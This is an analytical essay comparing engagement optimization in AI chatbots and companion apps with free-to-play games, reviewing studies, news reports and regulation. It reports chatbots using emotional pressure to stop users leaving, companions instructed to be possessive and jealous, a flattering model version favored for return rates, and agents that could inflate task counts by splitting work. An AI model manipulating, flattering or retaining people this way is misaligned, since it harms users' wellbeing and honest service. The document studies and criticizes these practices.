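Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk for longer find the chatbot more captivating, but did not ask users whether they were glad of the extra time. Their measure of length also left out the people most likely to have a problem. Half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500. A few very long conversations made the average unstable, so the team counted only conversations of up to 100 messages.

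### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer an ongoing relationship with an AI character, have since gained hundreds of millions of users. Many people say goodbye to the character before closing the app, which lets the software detect that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records.

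The researchers tested six companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user there. The share of replies that did was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and 0% for Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing.

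The researchers then tested the effect of such replies on 1,161 people. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies or a slightly different plain goodbye. They then rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

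| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user didn't answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
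| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hook about having one more thing to say worked best and did not make people significantly more likely to want to quit. A company that tracked cancellations might therefore drop the begging and keep the hook.

People who stayed were not necessarily enjoying themselves. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, but expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. This is better evidence of wanting without liking than the experiments on near misses in games provide, although people rated how much they expected to enjoy continuing, not how much they enjoyed it. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. About three quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving, and many people had replied out of politeness.

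The effect is large in relative terms but small in absolute time. If the hook added 82 seconds to each of the 12% to 23% of conversations that include a goodbye, the average conversation would grow by only 10 to 19 seconds. The participants were also paid and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so people who actually need to leave may be harder to delay.

The tests of the six apps can't show whether any company intended its chatbot to behave this way. Characters in fiction often plead with people to stay, and a model trained on novels could learn to do the same without being instructed to.

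There is direct evidence of intent at Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin obtained the instructions for Grok's companions for their Washington Post article, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The instructions told one companion, Ani, to be possessive and extremely jealous, and another to "toss in a fun question or a random story" if the conversation stalled. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment Grok* (2026) describes game-like mechanics in the companions' erotic roleplay and warns that even the companions built for teenagers became less safe in long conversations.

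### What large developers measure

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI therefore treats retention, though not session length, much as game studios do.

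*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company used these figures. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Four employees said that the version of GPT-4o released that month, which OpenAI soon withdrew for flattering users, had stood out in A/B tests partly because people were more likely to come back to it daily. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced intense competition and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

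*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. Relying on these signals had earlier raised the number of daily users by what a person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. The blogger ziyunli, in a post with the same title, quotes another passage from the article, which says that ChatGPT asked people to choose between two responses millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices did not improve much on OpenAI's tests of science or reasoning.

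These accounts describe training on approval, followed by a rise in usage. They don't show that OpenAI trained the model directly to bring people back. But a company can optimize usage without training on it. If it trains five versions of a model on people's preferences and releases the one with the highest return rate, it has selected for return visits, as a game studio does when it keeps the version that wins an A/B test on retention.

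The table separates what three companies measured, what they used to shape their chatbots, and what outsiders or the companies themselves have only inferred.

| Product | Measured | Used to shape the chatbot | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai, 2023 | Conversation length and retention | Predictions of whether users would carry on or request another reply | Longer conversations mean that people enjoy the chatbot more |
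| ChatGPT, 2025 | Daily, weekly and monthly return | Users' preferences in training, and A/B tests that included return rates in choosing a version | People return because ChatGPT is useful to them |
| Grok's companions, 2025 | "User active seconds", which Musk championed in meetings, according to two people | Written instructions to hold people's attention | The focus on active seconds led to those instructions |

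How a company earns money affects what kind of use it wants. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee brings in the same amount whether she sends ten messages or a thousand, but the company pays for the computing power each answer uses. A company that relied only on subscriptions would want her to renew but would have little reason to prolong her chats.

OpenAI now sells ads in ChatGPT, and advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, according to the company's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*. Longer use creates more chances to show an ad, as extra rounds do in a game. This gives OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations, but it is not evidence that the company has tuned ChatGPT to produce them. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. That choice resembles the one in free-to-play games between watching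 ads, paying and waiting.

### People who use chatbots for emotional support

Hooks and flattery may matter most to people with few other sources of support. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used general assistants such as ChatGPT for emotional support at least once a week. Eight also kept a diary for four weeks. Most participants had started with practical tasks and drifted toward personal matters, often without noticing.

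Several participants complained that the chatbot would not let a conversation end. One participant, P4, told it to stop asking questions, and it sent another message promising not to bother the user. Diary entries recorded sessions of 15 minutes to four hours. A participant who had built a romantic companion noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" after cutting back, and considered it an addiction.

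The same people also described benefits. They could talk at any hour without feeling judged or burdening friends, and some had given up therapy because they couldn't afford it. Many knew the risks and continued because the alternatives were worse. You can't tell from a return rate whether users are coming back for reasons like these or because of a hook.

Vecchione and colleagues attribute much of the heavy use to companies optimizing for engagement. Their interviews show how people experienced the chatbots, but not how companies trained them. For example, a model may end each reply with a question because it was trained to keep people talking, or because people rating its answers liked offers of further help.

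A larger study also links heavy use to worse outcomes. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. In the research on console and computer games, by contrast, recorded playtime barely predicted wellbeing. However, people who are already lonely or distressed may turn to a chatbot more often, so the ChatGPT study doesn't show that heavy use harmed them.

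The safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea stalled for months. OpenAI introduced reminders in August 2025, after reports of severe effects on some users. It later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, a share too small to have much effect on an average.

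### Rules on companion apps

American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025, and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires companies to tell users, at least every three hours of continued use, that they aren't talking to a human. If a company knows a user is a minor, California requires it to remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

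A three-hour reminder would not address a hook that adds 82 seconds. An earlier draft of the California bill addressed the problem more directly by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would probably cover companion apps too.

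### How assistants compare with games

| | Free-to-play casual game | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Return visits, rounds and spending | Return visits, messages, ratings and subscriptions |
| Lever | Difficulty, timers, rewards and prices | Tone, agreement, closing questions, memory and reminders |
| Visibility | Players see timers but not hidden changes in difficulty | Users see every word but may not recognize a tactic |
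| Outside check | Auditors can record timers and prices, but rarely hidden adjustments | Researchers can test replies in bulk, but rarely see usage data |
| Cost of leaving | Progress, streaks, purchases and friends in the game | Saved history, work routines and sometimes an emotional attachment |

Manipulative wording is easy to overlook. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people compared manipulative and neutral replies in 11 situations. They readily noticed false claims of authority and intrusive questions, but often missed flattery or regarded it as normal. Some preferred a reply even after recognizing it as manipulative, because they found it comforting or entertaining.

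Outsiders can test an assistant more thoroughly than a game because they can send it as many messages as they can afford. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) scored 13 models for 15 manipulation tactics in 1,000 invented situations. Scores for trying to make the user dependent averaged between two and three out of ten. Four capable models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored much higher overall than the rest. GPT-5.4 is also very capable but did not, so a highly capable model doesn't necessarily have a strong tendency to manipulate.

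These scores don't measure how often the models manipulate people in ordinary use. The researchers gave each model a hidden instruction about its main goal, and another model, GPT-4o, both played the user and scored the conversations. Such a test can still reveal a problem before release, which an outside audit of a game's difficulty system could seldom do.

Leaving an assistant can be harder than leaving a puzzle game. The participant with the romantic companion tried to move it to another service after an update changed its behavior, but felt he had recovered only a poor copy. Someone who uses an assistant to edit letters, however, may be able to switch in five minutes.

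### Where the comparison fails

People mostly play a casual game for the sake of playing, but they usually open an assistant to get something else done. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarizes data on ChatGPT in which practical guidance, writing and finding information made up about 78% of requests. With these requests, people can get what they need in a short visit, and a long visit can mean that they didn't get it.

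Suppose 100 people ask each of two versions of an assistant how to fix a printer. The first version solves the problem for 90 of them after two messages each. The second takes five messages each and solves it for 70. If everyone whose printer still doesn't work tries again the next day, the first version has 10 returning users and the second has 30. The second version scores higher on both conversation length and next-day return, even though it solves fewer problems.

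Over a longer period, people would probably give up on the second version, so monthly return is a better guide than daily return. But monthly return still depends on how often people need help. An assistant may satisfy someone who consults it once a year about her taxes, while someone who asks it every night whether her partner still loves her may be getting worse.

A match-three game mainly takes a player's time and money, but an assistant can also change what people believe about an illness, a colleague or themselves, and what they then decide to do. One bad answer in a one-minute conversation could harm someone more than a month of unwanted puzzles, so limits on time would not prevent this kind of harm.

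The comparison with games fits companion apps best, where conversation is the product. It fits less well when an assistant drafts a contract, although the same assistant may draft a contract and provide companionship for the same person in one evening.

### Agents that work unattended

Time spent in the app is even less informative when an assistant works alone. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, may work for hours while its user sleeps. A company may instead count how many tasks the user delegates or how much computing those tasks use.

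OpenAI already tracks something similar among its own researchers. A chart described by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day in late August. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices.

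Rising use probably means that the researchers find agents helpful, but spending also rises when an agent wastes effort or repeats failed work. The number of delegated tasks is a similarly flawed measure. Suppose people give an old agent ten tasks a day and it completes eight. They give its replacement twenty, and it completes ten. Delegated tasks have doubled, but completed tasks have risen by only a quarter, and failures have gone from two to ten. An agent could also raise the count by splitting one job into several or by proposing work that nobody needed.

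OpenAI also reports that in October 2026, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This completion rate is more informative than the spending figure because it measures whether the work got done, provided the agent doesn't decide what counts as complete.

### What companies could measure instead

For many tasks, a company could check the result later. It could see whether code still runs a month after the agent wrote it, or ask a user whether the printer works. The students who repaired faulty programs could tell which session had helped more, although they rated the sycophantic and corrective chatbots about equally.

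Personal advice is harder to check. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer an optional mode trained and tested on later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress toward a person's goals. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them, and could overrule its objections. Anderson and colleagues have not tested this mode, and they acknowledge the main difficulty, that feedback becomes sparse and noisy over long periods. If someone is happier six months after a conversation about her job, the advice may have had little to do with it.

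A next-day regret survey, like the one proposed for games, would be simpler. It would detect unwanted use, but not bad advice the user still believes.

Long-running control groups would help detect effects that build up slowly. The evidence for them comes mainly from social media, where relaxing Facebook's quality rules raised activity after a month but lowered it after two years. The Chai experiment also suggests running tests for longer, because the gain in retention kept growing throughout the 30 days. AI companies replace their models every few months, so they could hardly keep people on an old one for two years. They could instead withhold one feature, such as closing questions or unprompted messages, from the same random group of users even as the models change.

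Making it easy for users to leave requires less research. When someone says goodbye, the chatbot can say goodbye and stop. Flourish did this, or at least avoided emotional pressure, in all 200 tests, so its true rate of manipulative replies is probably below 2%. In the experiment, people who received a plain goodbye left after 16 seconds on average. A company that believes its users welcome a parting question could offer one as an optional setting and see how many users turn it on.

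People could also set their own limits. The best evidence again comes from other apps. In the experiment on smartphone use, optional daily limits cut time on social media and similar apps by 16%. ChatGPT's break reminder is much weaker, since a user can dismiss it by pressing "Keep chatting". Chai set a firmer limit of 70 messages a day for free users, but people could pay to remove it, so it worked more like a game's energy timer than a safeguard.

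A limit that holds until the next day would suit someone who wants to stop chatting at midnight. But it could be dangerous for a person who turns to the chatbot in a crisis, so a companion app would need to keep crisis help available after the limit is reached.
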